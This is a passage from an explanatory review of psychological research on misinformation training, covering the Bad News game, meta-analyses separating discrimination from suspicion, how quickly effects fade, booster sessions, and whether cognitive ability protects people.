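*Averages before and after the game. Where people took several later tests, the second figure is the average of those. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.*

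Suspicion rose among the players in every row, while discrimination barely changed. The improvement in the first survey is doubtful because the researchers had made up the three false items but taken the two true ones from major world news. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that players rated those two close to the top of the scale before they had played. If nobody doubts the true items, added suspicion can lower only the ratings of the false ones, which looks like better judgment. In the second Go Viral! study, the control group improved almost as much as the players, so most of the players' gain probably came from taking the test again.

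The games in the table may still improve judgment slightly. In all four experiments with a control group, the players did better than the controls by 0.01 to 0.03 of area. A gain of that size would make a player one to three percentage points more likely to rate a random true headline above a random false one, and experiments with 54 to 151 players could easily miss it. Suspicion rose by 0.11 to 0.23 more among players than among controls. The data are therefore as consistent with a tiny gain in judgment as with none, while the rise in suspicion is much clearer.

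How much the added suspicion matters depends on how suspicious people already are. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarize 67 papers from 40 countries with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. But in 203 of the 303, they made slightly more mistakes about true news than about false news. People who already lean toward doubt gain little from becoming more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that rejecting good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines is arguably more harmful than believing that 5G towers cause the disease. They also cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading content lowered belief in both true and false headlines. If the games only made people more suspicious, a one-line warning might have the same effect in a few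 seconds.

### Replications in Canada and India

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), a Canadian group that belonged to neither camp, tested the same idea with new data in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*. They had four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria each repeat the experiment by Basol and colleagues. The teams wrote tweets suited to Canada and used eight true tweets and 24 false ones, to better measure how the game affects trust in true claims. In all, 353 students played either Bad News or Tetris.

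All four teams reproduced the original finding. Belief in false tweets fell among Bad News players (d = 0.58) but not among Tetris players. But belief in true tweets fell nearly as far (d = 0.51). Bad News players were no better than Tetris players at telling true tweets from false ones, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, and the data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on this ability as if it had one. One team found a somewhat larger drop for false tweets than for true ones (p = 0.04), but this could easily be chance when four teams run the same test.

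Stafford cites *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) as independent evidence of the same pattern. Hoes and colleagues studied measures such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, so their results bear less directly on inoculation games. But the results suggest that the problem is not limited to Bad News, and that many ways of talking about misinformation make people doubt news in general.

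The best result for the game Bad News came from India, where Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 adults recruited through universities. Discrimination improved by d = 0.45, and the true headlines were not too well known to be doubted. Seabrooke and colleagues compared this result with those of 13 other experiments on the game, some of which added exercises to it. Six of the 14 found a significant improvement in discrimination on at least some headlines, but outside India none of these improvements was larger than 0.19. Suspicion rose in ten of the twelve experiments that reported it. In one with 1,216 participants, suspicion rose by 0.37 while discrimination changed by 0.02.

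The Indian experiment had a flaw that could account for its unusual result. Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. If the second set was easier, people would have improved without learning anything. Seabrooke and colleagues therefore recruited 150 people of Indian nationality online and gave them the same headlines, but half saw the two sets in the opposite order. This counterbalancing cancels out any difference in difficulty between the sets.

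With both orders combined, neither discrimination nor suspicion changed significantly. Among the roughly 75 people who saw the headlines in the original order, suspicion rose and discrimination did not. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.30, so it is good evidence against a gain of 0.45 among people like these. It could not rule out a much smaller gain, especially since each test contained only two true headlines. The sample also differed from the original in that more than half had postgraduate education and all took part through an online research platform. The combined result doesn't fit the critics' account very well either, because if playing Bad News reliably makes people suspicious, it should have done so here.

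### Two large syntheses with opposite answers

The training's developers, Maertens et al. (2020), found that ratings of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 on a seven-point scale after people played Bad News. They called the measure unreliable because it used so few items, and noted that ratings of real news rose in a related study. The reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gives their argument some support. In an experiment with 480 players, suspicion rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on one set of headlines but only from 0.14 to 0.17, an insignificant change, on another. A general distrust of news should have appeared on both sets.

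Two years later, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller reply in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using the same theory as the critics to separate discrimination from suspicion. The team included Sander van der Linden, one of the designers of Bad News. They found that games and videos both improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and that neither made people more suspicious overall. Stafford notes that in the main graph, the curve for trained people bows further toward perfect performance along its whole length, which means they did better at the task whatever their level of suspicion.

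The evidence that training sharpens judgment is strongest for the videos. The original video experiments paired each manipulative post with a neutral one on the same subject, so famous true headlines could not inflate the results, and nobody rated the posts twice. Trained viewers still distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones better than untrained viewers did. The criticism of the games doesn't apply to these experiments, but only two of the six newer videos clearly improved discernment.

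*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also provides some evidence that training need not spread doubt. Its exploratory tests covered four kinds of climate statement: true and false statements for and against climate action. People who had received an inoculation about accuracy became slightly better at judging false statements against climate action (d = 0.11). Their judgments of the other three kinds, including both kinds of true statement, did not change meaningfully. This pattern fits a specific skill rather than general suspicion, but the effect is very small.

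Other syntheses draw favorable conclusions from less suitable evidence. Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants and concluded that inoculation helps people tell real information from misinformation. Only 12 of the 42 studies measured how well people did this when judging credibility, and only 8 measured it for sharing. Even those studies used discernment, which can change when only suspicion has changed. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 85,373 participants, about twice as many, but measures only how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it. Even with the larger sample, these outcomes can't show whether people also lost trust in honest content.

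The main evidence on the other side is *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a network meta-analysis of the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments. This method compares several kinds of training, including those that no experiment has tested against each other, by comparing each with untrained people.

| Approach | Change in d′ | Shift toward calling items false |
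|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy training | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Accuracy prompts | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Payment for accuracy | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

*Differences from untrained people in the main analysis. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty of each estimate.*

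Inoculation made people slightly more suspicious and no better at telling true from false. Paying people for accuracy made them better at telling the two apart without making them more suspicious. Since paying people doesn't teach them anything, they must already have been able to do better than they usually do in these experiments, and some of their mistakes come from not trying very hard. A training program that only makes people more attentive could therefore seem to have taught them a skill.

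The estimate for inoculation is much less certain than the total of 30,530 suggests. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received inoculation, according to the supplement. The analysts also had to turn ratings into true-or-false answers. On scales with an odd number of points, such as the seven-point scales in the Bad News studies, they treated the middle answer as missing and left out participants with missing values. Overall they lost about 28 percent of the data. Dropping the middle answers could hide a benefit, because the analysis would not count the improvement of someone who was unsure about a false headline before training and correctly doubted it afterward. A check restricted to scales with an even number of points could not show whether this affected the estimate for inoculation, because its data included nobody who had received it.

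### Why the syntheses disagree

The analyses differ partly because they pooled different experiments. The network meta-analysis had few inoculated people, while Simchon and colleagues had 33 experiments on inoculation alone, including the videos. Adding the videos cannot be the whole reason, because Simchon and colleagues also report better discrimination and no added suspicion for the games. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also used the designers' own studies, so their analysis probably shares some data with that of Simchon and colleagues. The difference over the games must therefore come from the later experiments, the statistical methods or both.

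Stafford's main worry about the favorable synthesis is that all the data came from one extended research group. The data and code are open, and Stafford finds no particular error. But if the experiments share a weakness, pooling 33 of them won't average it out. The false items might, for example, have clear but unrealistic signs of being false. A headline that a researcher writes to illustrate a conspiracy theory may be an unusually pure example. People who have just had a lesson on conspiracy theories could do well on the test and still miss the subtler versions that appear in real news.

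The studies also differ in what they count as a correct answer. Take a true headline such as "Grandmother, 91, left in agony for 19 hours as hospital bosses look away". A trained reader may flag its emotional language, which is arguably the right answer on a test of whether items are manipulative but a false alarm on a test of whether they are true. Researchers could conclude from the first test that the reader's judgment had improved, and from the second that the reader had only become more suspicious. Inoculation teaches people to recognize techniques, so it is harsh to test them on truth. But such a test is a fair way to check the claim that training protects people against misinformation, and it is a loss if people learn to distrust true reports because they are emotional.

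Having people rate the same items twice can also distort the results. In the Canadian replications, even Tetris players grew slightly more suspicious at the second rating (d = 0.22), and the Go Viral! control group got better at telling true from false. Without a control group, researchers would credit both changes to the training. Using new items the second time avoids this problem, but unless researchers counterbalance the items, it creates the one that Seabrooke and colleagues found in the Indian experiment. In the best design, researchers randomly assign people to training or a control activity, test them once, and use true and false items that are equally unfamiliar.

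By that standard, the evidence that short videos improve judgment is better than the evidence that Bad News does. The Canadian replications of the game in its usual form found a large increase in suspicion and no detectable increase in discrimination. These results deserve considerable weight because the researchers were outside both camps and used more true items than the original study. Discrimination may still improve by a few percentage points, which a pooled sample of 37,025 people could detect and a sample of 353 could not. In June 2025, shortly before the favorable synthesis appeared, Pfänder and Altay still considered it "not (yet) clear" whether misinformation interventions in general improve people's judgment or only make them more skeptical. They are running their own signal detection meta-analysis, which would usefully add a third group's answer.

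### Practice with honest news

Bad News players get plenty of practice producing manipulation but almost none recognizing honest news. If that is why they become too suspicious, it should help them to judge both real news and misinformation and learn which answers were wrong. Leder and colleagues (2024) added feedback exercises of this kind to Bad News and to Harmony Square, a similar game about political manipulation. Players who did the exercises told real news from misinformation better than those who only played, mainly because they got better at recognizing real news.

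Seabrooke and colleagues list the signal detection results for three of these experiments. In the largest, with 2,558 people, discrimination rose slightly among those who played Bad News and did the feedback exercises (d = 0.06), and did not change significantly among those who only played (d = −0.05). Suspicion rose in both groups, but less than half as much among those who did the exercises (0.16 against 0.35). The other two experiments had no comparison group. In one, with 419 people, neither measure changed significantly. In the other, with 882 people, discrimination improved by 0.19 and suspicion fell by 0.10, the only significant fall in suspicion on the list. The gains in discrimination are small, but the exercises seem to correct the fault that critics had found in the game.

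Practice may also work without a game. In *An inductive learning intervention to improve news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and Hanoch had people classify news items so that they could work out the differences between true and false news from examples instead of learning a list of techniques. The benefit shrank when the items went from easy to hard and people earned badges for doing well, perhaps because the badges drew attention to how much worse they were doing as the items got harder. In a further experiment with 438 people, the hard items came first, and the training significantly improved people's ability to tell true news from false.

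## How fast does the training fade, and can it be renewed?

Most of the researchers discussed so far tested people within minutes of training them. But the hospital manager might take a course in March and not get the seller's letter until May, when some of the benefit will have faded.

The most thorough evidence on fading comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, in which Rakoen Maertens and colleagues report five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. The team preregistered all five, recording its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. One experiment used a text, one Bad News, and three a video about emotional language.

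### Text, game and video over a month

The text defended only the claim that climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Participants later read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused warming (the correct answer is 97%). Among people with no training, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had just read the training text, the average rose from 85% to 92%.

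Bad News players rated how reliable misleading posts were. Viewers of the 30-second video were scored on how well they could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

| Training | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24* | not given* |
| Video | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 |

*Differences between trained and untrained people who had no booster, as Cohen's d. The video row comes from the last of the three video experiments. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.*

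The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days, and 38 percent remained after 29 days. Had it kept fading at the initial rate, less than a tenth would have been left by then. People forget most things this way, quickly at first and then more slowly. The early drop counts against McGuire's idea that protection grows in the days after training as people think of their own arguments.

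Nine days after playing Bad News, people retained about a third of the original effect, too little to distinguish statistically from zero. The study may have been too small to detect what remained, because more people dropped out than expected, leaving about 135 per group instead of the 220 the researchers wanted. The data were only 1.4 times as likely with no effect as with one at nine days, and 2.7 times as likely at 29 days, which is weak evidence either way.

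The text's narrow subject probably helped its effect last. The text taught one claim and the test asked about the same claim, so anyone who remembered the text already knew much of the answer. Bad News players, by contrast, had to apply six general techniques to unfamiliar posts. The results therefore don't show that text lasts longer than games in general, and the researchers cite another experiment in which the effect of a text faded faster than that of a game when both taught techniques. Training on a single claim is also of little use to someone who can't predict which claim will come up.

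Since the game's score covers only misleading posts, players may have been losing their skill or just becoming less suspicious. An earlier experiment suggests that falling suspicion was at least part of the reason. *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020) gives the average ratings of 54 players on a seven-point scale. Straight after the game, trust in fake headlines fell from 3.14 to 2.64 and trust in real ones from 4.62 to 4.23. Two months later, trust had risen to 2.90 for fake headlines and 4.60 for real ones. The gap between the two grew from 1.48 before the game to 1.59 just after it and 1.70 two months later. Only three headlines were real, so these figures are rough, but some of the "fading" may have been players recovering their trust in honest news.

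### A test straight after training is also practice

The video seems to have lasted best, with 78 percent of its effect left after 29 days. But everyone in that experiment had also judged ten posts immediately after watching. In the first of the three video experiments, each person took only one test, either immediately or two weeks later. The researchers report that without a booster, the video's effect was no longer statistically significant within the first two weeks. They count the immediate test as a kind of booster because it makes people use what they have just learned.

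*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on whether taking a test right after inoculation training helps its effect last. In the first, with 503 people, some of those who watched an inoculation video judged social media posts straight afterward. Forty-eight hours later, they were still better at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones than a control group who had not seen the video (d = 0.42), while those who had only watched the video were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). The second experiment, with 673 people and a game, gave very similar results, and the immediate test also improved people's memory of the lessons. Showing people unrelated videos alongside the training did no detectable harm, so distraction is a less likely reason for the fading than lack of practice.

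The 503 people were split among several groups, so the study could have missed a small effect that remained in people who didn't take the immediate test. The effect of the climate text also lasted for weeks in people who had not taken an immediate test, so training doesn't always wear off within two days. Even so, the finding matters for video campaigns, because people who see an ad on YouTube don't normally practice afterward. The lack of practice may be one reason the YouTube viewers in the 2022 study did so little better than other users. The finding also makes it harder to attribute the five-month Instagram result to a 19-second video, and differences between the groups could already explain that result.

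Repeated tests can make training look almost permanent. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* reports three experiments with Bad News, including the one with the 54 players above. In the first, people took a test straight after playing and three more over the next three months. Trust in fake headlines initially fell by 0.53 points more among Bad News players than among Tetris players, and the difference was still 0.53 at the end of the three months. In the second experiment, people took one test straight after playing and another two months later. The difference fell from 0.42 to 0.15 and was no longer significant. The extra tests in the first experiment apparently served as practice that kept the effect from fading.

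This is fairly good news for trainers. Practice is easy to add, and Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024) found in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* that exercises with feedback also improve judgment. A graded exercise at the end of a course might therefore make the training more effective and longer lasting. It also means that a follow-up study that tests people immediately after training measures the combined effect of the training and the practice.

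### Dropouts and familiar headlines

People who return for a follow-up a month later are unlikely to be typical of those who started. The text and game experiments of 2025 lost nearly half of the people due to return after a month, and the last video experiment lost 60 percent. The researchers recruited all three video samples to match the American population in age, but the people who completed the first two experiments averaged 46 years old and those who completed the last averaged 53. In the two-month Bad News experiment, 57 percent of the people who started followed the news closely, compared with 68 percent of those who finished.

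Dropout rates were similar in the trained and untrained groups of the 2025 experiments, so the comparison between those who stayed is probably fair. But the people who stayed may also be the ones who paid attention to the training and remember it, in which case the effect fades faster in the population than in the data. The figure of 78 percent for the video is especially doubtful because it compares 5,703 people at the start with the 2,220 who finished. Even if we ignore dropout, chance variation means the 29-day effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.37, or from about a third of the initial effect to larger than the initial effect.

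Reusing headlines creates another problem, because people may repeat their earlier answers from memory. In the third of the older Bad News experiments, players got headlines at the follow-up that they had not rated before. Their average rating of fake news hardly changed, from 2.83 to 2.79. Players in the first experiment gave the same headlines an average of 2.63 at the follow-up, after having already rated them twice. Remembered answers don't seem to explain much of the lasting effect.

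But using new headlines means that the two tests may again differ in difficulty. In that third experiment, trust in headlines using emotion rose by 0.74 points at the follow-up, while trust in headlines using impersonation fell by 0.59. Players are very unlikely to have forgotten one technique and suddenly mastered another, so the new headlines must have differed from the old ones in how believable they were. The average may have stayed steady partly by luck.

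### Do people forget, or stop caring?

Maertens and colleagues compared three explanations for why protection fades. On the motivation account, which follows McGuire, a sense of threat makes people want to resist, and protection fades as they lose that motivation. On the memory account, people resist as long as they remember what they learned. On the third account, which combines the two, motivated people learn the lesson better, but how long they stay protected depends mainly on memory.

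The researchers tested people's memory with 12 factual questions about the training. They measured motivation as people's average agreement with three statements, such as that thinking about misinformation "makes me want to defend my attitudes against deceptive news". They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the training's effect worked through memory and how much through motivation.

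Memory was consistently a better predictor than motivation. In the game experiment, motivation had no significant direct effect on how people rated misinformation and mattered only through its link with memory. In the text experiment and the last video experiment, both mattered. The memory questions were less reliable than the motivation questions, because people's answers to them were less consistent with one another. Unreliable measures usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so memory may matter more than these results suggest.

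This is still mostly a correlation. Someone who watches a video attentively will remember more of it and will probably also read the test posts more carefully, even if memory contributes nothing to the judgment. For the text, some correlation was to be expected because the test of protection was close to a test of recall. Better evidence would come from changing people's memory or motivation and seeing whether protection changes too, which the boosters were meant to do.

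### Boosters after ten days

A booster is a later, usually shorter, repetition of the training. In the 2025 experiments, people got one after about ten days. Readers of the climate text read it again, and Bad News players got the five-minute version of the game. In the last video experiment, people saw one of three boosters or an unrelated video. One was the original video again. Another, the threat video, used emotional music to warn about manipulative content but did not explain any methods. The third, the memory video, explained again how emotional language misleads, without the music or warnings.

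| Training and booster | Effect after 29 days (d) | Share of the first effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no booster | 0.28 | 38% |
| Text, read again | 0.48 | 64% |
| Video, no booster | 0.23 | 78% |
| Video, watched again | 0.25 | 85% |
| Video, then threat video | 0.26 | 87% |
| Video, then memory video | 0.44 | 149% |

*Effects compared with untrained people. The shares are the 29-day effect divided by the effect straight after the first training.*

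A second reading of the text seems to have helped. Three weeks after it, the effect was larger than it had been eight days after a single reading. But the direct comparison between people who had read the text once and those who had read it twice was not quite significant (d = 0.19, p = 0.085), so the true benefit may be small.

For the video, only the memory booster clearly helped. People who received it did better at the task than viewers had done right after the first video. On average, they did better than about 67 percent of untrained people, compared with 59 percent for those who had no booster. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Watching the original video again had almost no effect, and helped no more than watching the threat video.

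This result does not fit the memory account well. Rewatching the original video improved recall of its content compared with no booster (d = 0.33), at least as much as the memory video did (d = 0.27). If better recall were enough, both groups should have become better at spotting manipulation. The results for the game also suggest that recall is not enough. Its booster improved recall considerably compared with a single play (d = 0.54), but after 29 days the single-play, booster and control groups did not differ significantly in how they rated misinformation (p = 0.073). The researchers nevertheless list this booster among those that worked. Perhaps the memory video succeeded because its new, plainer explanation helped people understand the idea better as well as remember it.

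The threat video can't rule out the motivation account either, because it didn't make people more motivated (d = 0.02). In the published peer review of *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, the inoculation researcher John Banas doubted that the video was likely to work. Threat is supposed to make people think through the material, and this video gave them no material.

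Another reviewer objected to calling a 30-day effect "long-term" and thought it unfair to keep comparing the training to a vaccine. Maertens and colleagues replied that in memory research, "long-term" can mean anything longer than a few seconds. They kept the word "inoculation" but added that the training generally protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off faster. They also predicted that more than five boosters would make the effect last for many months. That is plausible because repetition works well for other kinds of learning, but no participant in their experiments received more than one booster.

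All this evidence comes from overlapping teams that include people who designed the training. They had little to gain from finding that it fades within days, so that finding is easier to believe than the more hopeful ones about boosters.

### Cognitive ability needs no booster

Cognitive ability is fairly stable in adults. People who do well on an intelligence test for their age usually still do years later, though some abilities, such as quick reasoning, decline with age. A manager who could work out in March that the seller's savings figures don't add up can still do so in May, but a tired or hurried manager may not use that ability to check the figures in either month.

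A hospital that relies on training has to keep renewing it, but each renewal can be short. In the first video experiment, a 30-second version worked as well as one lasting nearly two minutes. Deciding when to repeat the training is harder, because follow-up after a booster lasted only about three weeks.

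## How much does higher cognitive ability protect people who have had no training?

Cognitive ability lasts longer than the effects of training, but it might give people little protection. People have to understand an argument before they can fall for it, and people with higher cognitive ability can understand more arguments.

### Why able people might be easier to persuade

McGuire built this point into a general theory of persuasion in the 1960s. A person must first take a message in, by paying attention to it and understanding it, which McGuire called reception. The person must then accept it, which he called yielding. The chance that a message persuades someone is the product of the two:

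chance of persuasion = chance of reception × chance of yielding after reception

Higher ability raises the first chance, because able people understand more. It lowers the second, because they are better at finding counterarguments. Whether they are easier or harder to persuade therefore depends on the message, as these invented figures show:

| Reader's ability | Yields after taking a message in | Takes in a slogan | Persuaded by the slogan | Takes in a technical report | Persuaded by the report |
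|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 95% | 57% | 30% | 18% |
| Medium | 40% | 98% | 39% | 70% | 28% |
| High | 20% | 100% | 20% | 90% | 18% |

Nearly everyone understands a slogan, so slogans persuade steadily fewer people as ability rises. A technical report persuades few people of low ability, who can't follow it, and few of high ability, who can answer it, so it most often persuades people in the middle. If a seller's case to a hospital depends on a long calculation of savings, a manager who can follow the calculation but can't find the mistake may be more likely to be misled than one who can't follow it.

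The manager who gives up isn't necessarily safe, though. Chaiken (1980) distinguishes careful processing of a message's content from heuristic processing, in which people rely on simple rules, such as judging a message by its source. A manager could trust the calculation without working through it because the seller is a well-known company.

Researchers soon asked which half of McGuire's theory matters more. *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) reports two studies of the idea that competence affects attitude change because competent people argue back more, and describes reception as an unlikely explanation. In 1992 Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood published a meta-analysis of how intelligence and self-esteem relate to how easily people are influenced. More intelligent people were harder to influence overall. People with medium self-esteem were the easiest to influence, as McGuire's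 theory predicted, but Rhodes and Wood found no such peak for intelligence.

Their result suggests that in most experiments, higher-ability people's advantage in arguing back outweighs their advantage in understanding. It doesn't refute the theory, which predicts a peak only for messages that many people have trouble following.

### Judging headlines

Headlines are more like the slogan than the technical report, so the theory predicts that people with higher cognitive ability will be harder to mislead with them. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled individual answers from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments of true and false headlines. If an experiment tested an intervention, they used only its control group. People judged 68 percent of the headlines correctly and did about equally well on true and false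 ones.

Higher CRT scores went with better discrimination (β = 0.66) and more readiness to call news false (β = −0.19). The first figure is the difference in d′ between people two standard deviations apart on the test, such as one person a standard deviation below average and another a standard deviation above. The second is the corresponding change in how readily they call a headline true. Together with the average d′ of 1.19, these estimates imply the following for a typical headline:

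| CRT score | False headlines flagged (H) | True headlines flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 64% | 31% | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| One standard deviation above average | 81% | 26% | 1.52 | −0.13 |

*Calculated from the estimates of Sultan and colleagues, for people who are average in other respects.*

The high scorer catches more false headlines and wrongly flags fewer true ones, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the difference. The high scorer judges about 77 percent of all headlines correctly, compared with about 67 percent for the low scorer, but still believes almost one false headline in five.

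The true difference may be smaller than the pooled estimate. Hubeny and colleagues found correlations between cognitive reflection and discrimination of 0.30 among 274 people judging political headlines and 0.32 among 222 people judging claims about COVID-19 vaccines. On the scale used by Sultan and colleagues, these are differences in d′ of about 0.29 and 0.44. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* reported a correlation of 0.18 among 634 people at Chilean universities, or a difference of about 0.32. These studies used some CRT problems that need little arithmetic. If the pooled experiments relied more on arithmetic, skill with numbers could explain part of their larger figure. The pooled participants may also have varied more in ability or effort than the people in the smaller studies.

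Education predicted discrimination much more weakly than the CRT did. Its estimated effect was 0.07, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.13, and even the top of that range is only a fifth of the estimate for the CRT. More educated people were also slightly more inclined to call headlines true. But the analysis held CRT score, age and politics constant, so it would miss any improvement in judgment that comes from school making people more reflective.

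Older people discriminated better than younger ones (β = 0.38), although quick reasoning tends to decline with age. Sultan and colleagues suggest that knowledge built up over a lifetime could be one reason, but they warn that older people who take part in online studies may be unusually comfortable with the internet. If knowledge is one reason, logic puzzles don't measure everything that protects people.

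In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 people judged 32 headlines, and about half the people had only six seconds for each. The limit lowered average d′ from 1.44 to 1.17. High CRT scorers had about the same advantage in both groups (β = 0.30 without the limit and 0.04 lower with it). They apparently didn't need extra time, so they may have noticed more at first glance or already known more about the news. The limit was mild, though, because people in a pilot study without one typically took about seven seconds.

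### Does ability make political bias worse?

People tend to believe headlines that suit their politics. A person who reasons well could use that skill to find fault with news they dislike and make excuses for news they like. Researchers use the term "motivated reflection" for a pattern in which better analytical thinkers favor politically congenial news more strongly than other people do. This pattern concerns how readily people believe each side's news, so better analytical thinkers can show it and still be good at telling true news from false.

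Sultan and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in the pooled experiments (β = 0.16). On average, the pull of politics was 0.29, measured as the difference in readiness to believe headlines two standard deviations apart in how well they suited the reader's politics. The interaction implies a pull of about 0.21 for low CRT scorers and 0.37 for high scorers. That sounds like a serious drawback of being good at reasoning, but high scorers also discriminate better. Putting both effects together gives these error rates:

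| Headline | Low scorers' errors | High scorers' errors |
|---|---|---|
| False and congenial | 39% | 23% |
| False and uncongenial | 33% | 15% |
| True and congenial | 27% | 20% |
| True and uncongenial | 36% | 34% |

*Calculated from the estimates of Sultan and colleagues, for CRT scores one standard deviation below and above average, and headlines equally far toward or against the reader's politics.*

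High scorers make fewer errors than low scorers on every kind of headline, including false ones that favor their own side. The difference is very small for true headlines they would rather not believe, because high scorers are also more inclined to reject unwelcome news, which cancels out most of their advantage in telling true from false.

Researchers disagree about whether motivated reflection exists. In their 2022 experiment, Sultan and colleagues found it among people who had unlimited time (β = 0.11) but saw no clear sign of it among those who had six seconds. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, though it would make sense if people need time to rationalize. Batailler and colleagues found no motivated reflection in an earlier study that also separated discrimination from response bias. Sultan and colleagues cite two further studies with large, representative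 samples that failed to replicate the effect. A small true effect could explain why small studies miss it, but not why these two large ones did. Researchers also define the effect differently and measure ability in different ways, from numeracy to education, so some of them may be testing different things.

Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits, including cognitive reflection, intellectual humility, self-esteem and narcissism, and found that none reliably predicted myside bias. They had expected ten of them to be related to it. Some correlations were significant in one study, but none held up in both. The correlation with cognitive reflection was 0.11 for political headlines and −0.12 for vaccine claims, neither significant. Even actively open-minded thinking, which some researchers define as a way of avoiding myside bias, wasn't reliably associated with less of it.

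Their samples were too small to rule out motivated reflection. An effect as weak as the one in the pooled data would be a correlation of only about 0.1, which a study of 250 people would usually miss. But they should have detected a strong reduction in myside bias from reflection, and they didn't.

None of the 15 traits reliably predicted people's general threshold for belief either. That limits how much reflection can help, because in the political study the threshold was a better predictor than discrimination of who would believe false headlines that suited their side. A reflective manager may be better at telling sound reports from unsound ones but still believe nearly everything, or be just as partial as other managers to the hospital's usual supplier.

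### Tests of intelligence instead of the CRT

Few studies of misinformation use a proper test of cognitive ability. Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, measured one part of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned methods. Participants had to work out what follows from each of ten sets of statements, such as a rule about when an engine's pedal is depressed and a fact about whether the oil is dripping.

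The participants first read about an invented trial at an Estonian technology company, where employees chose their own working hours. One group read a neutral account. The other read that the company had lost money because people were working late and inefficiently. That group later read in a fact-check that the losses had come from expired supply contracts instead. Everyone rated how they felt about free working hours twice, before and after the misinformed group saw the correction.

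In both experiments, with 355 and 725 people, those who reasoned better changed their attitudes more after the correction. A score one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test went with about a sixth of a standard deviation more change (β = 0.15 and 0.17). The evidence from the first experiment is weak (p = 0.044), and Hutmacher and colleagues had planned to use a stricter significance threshold but dropped it. The evidence from the second is much stronger (p = 0.001). People's enjoyment of thinking, known as need for cognition, made no clear difference on its own.

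Better reasoners changed more after the correction, but they didn't end up clearly less misinformed. The remaining gap between the misinformed and neutral groups didn't depend significantly on reasoning ability in either experiment. Better reasoners may have absorbed more of the false story at first and so had more to correct, as McGuire's theory would allow. Or the remaining gap may have been too small for differences to show up, since it wasn't statistically significant in the larger experiment.

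The experiments show that intelligence helps people use a correction once someone else has supplied it. They don't show whether it helps people detect a falsehood for themselves, because nothing in the article would have let even a very intelligent reader deduce that the story was false and the supply contracts had expired.

Hutmacher and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by De keersmaecker and Roets, in which people read a description of a young woman that included a false report that she had stolen drugs. The experiment measured cognitive ability with a vocabulary test, which depends on what people have learned. After the report was corrected, people with higher scores no longer held the theft against her, but people with lower scores still did to some extent.

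Misinformation can also change what people remember. In experiments on eyewitness memory, people watch an event such as a filmed theft, then read or hear an account with false details, and later answer questions about what they saw. Some report the false details as part of the event. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O’Mahony and Greene, 2024) reviews nine such studies of adults. In 21 of the 23 results, people with higher cognitive ability were less susceptible to the false details, at least under some conditions.

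That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Eleven of the 23 results came from the same 436 people in one study by Zhu and colleagues. Some of the other favorable results held only under particular conditions. For example, working memory helped only people who believed they had taken a drug that boosts thinking. The review also left out unpublished work, and studies that find no effect are often harder to publish.

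Fluid reasoning seems to protect memory better than verbal knowledge does, though most of the evidence comes from one group of students. Zhu and colleagues found that scores on a test of abstract reasoning with patterns correlated at −0.35 with accepting false details, compared with −0.13 for a test of verbal intelligence. In the largest study in the review, with 1,165 people, vocabulary made no difference. CRT scores predicted better memory in one study but not in another.

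This kind of protection could matter to the hospital manager, who may read the contract and the seller's letter and later have to remember which one contained the promise of free repairs. But remembering the source of a claim is a different skill from judging whether the letter's argument is sound.

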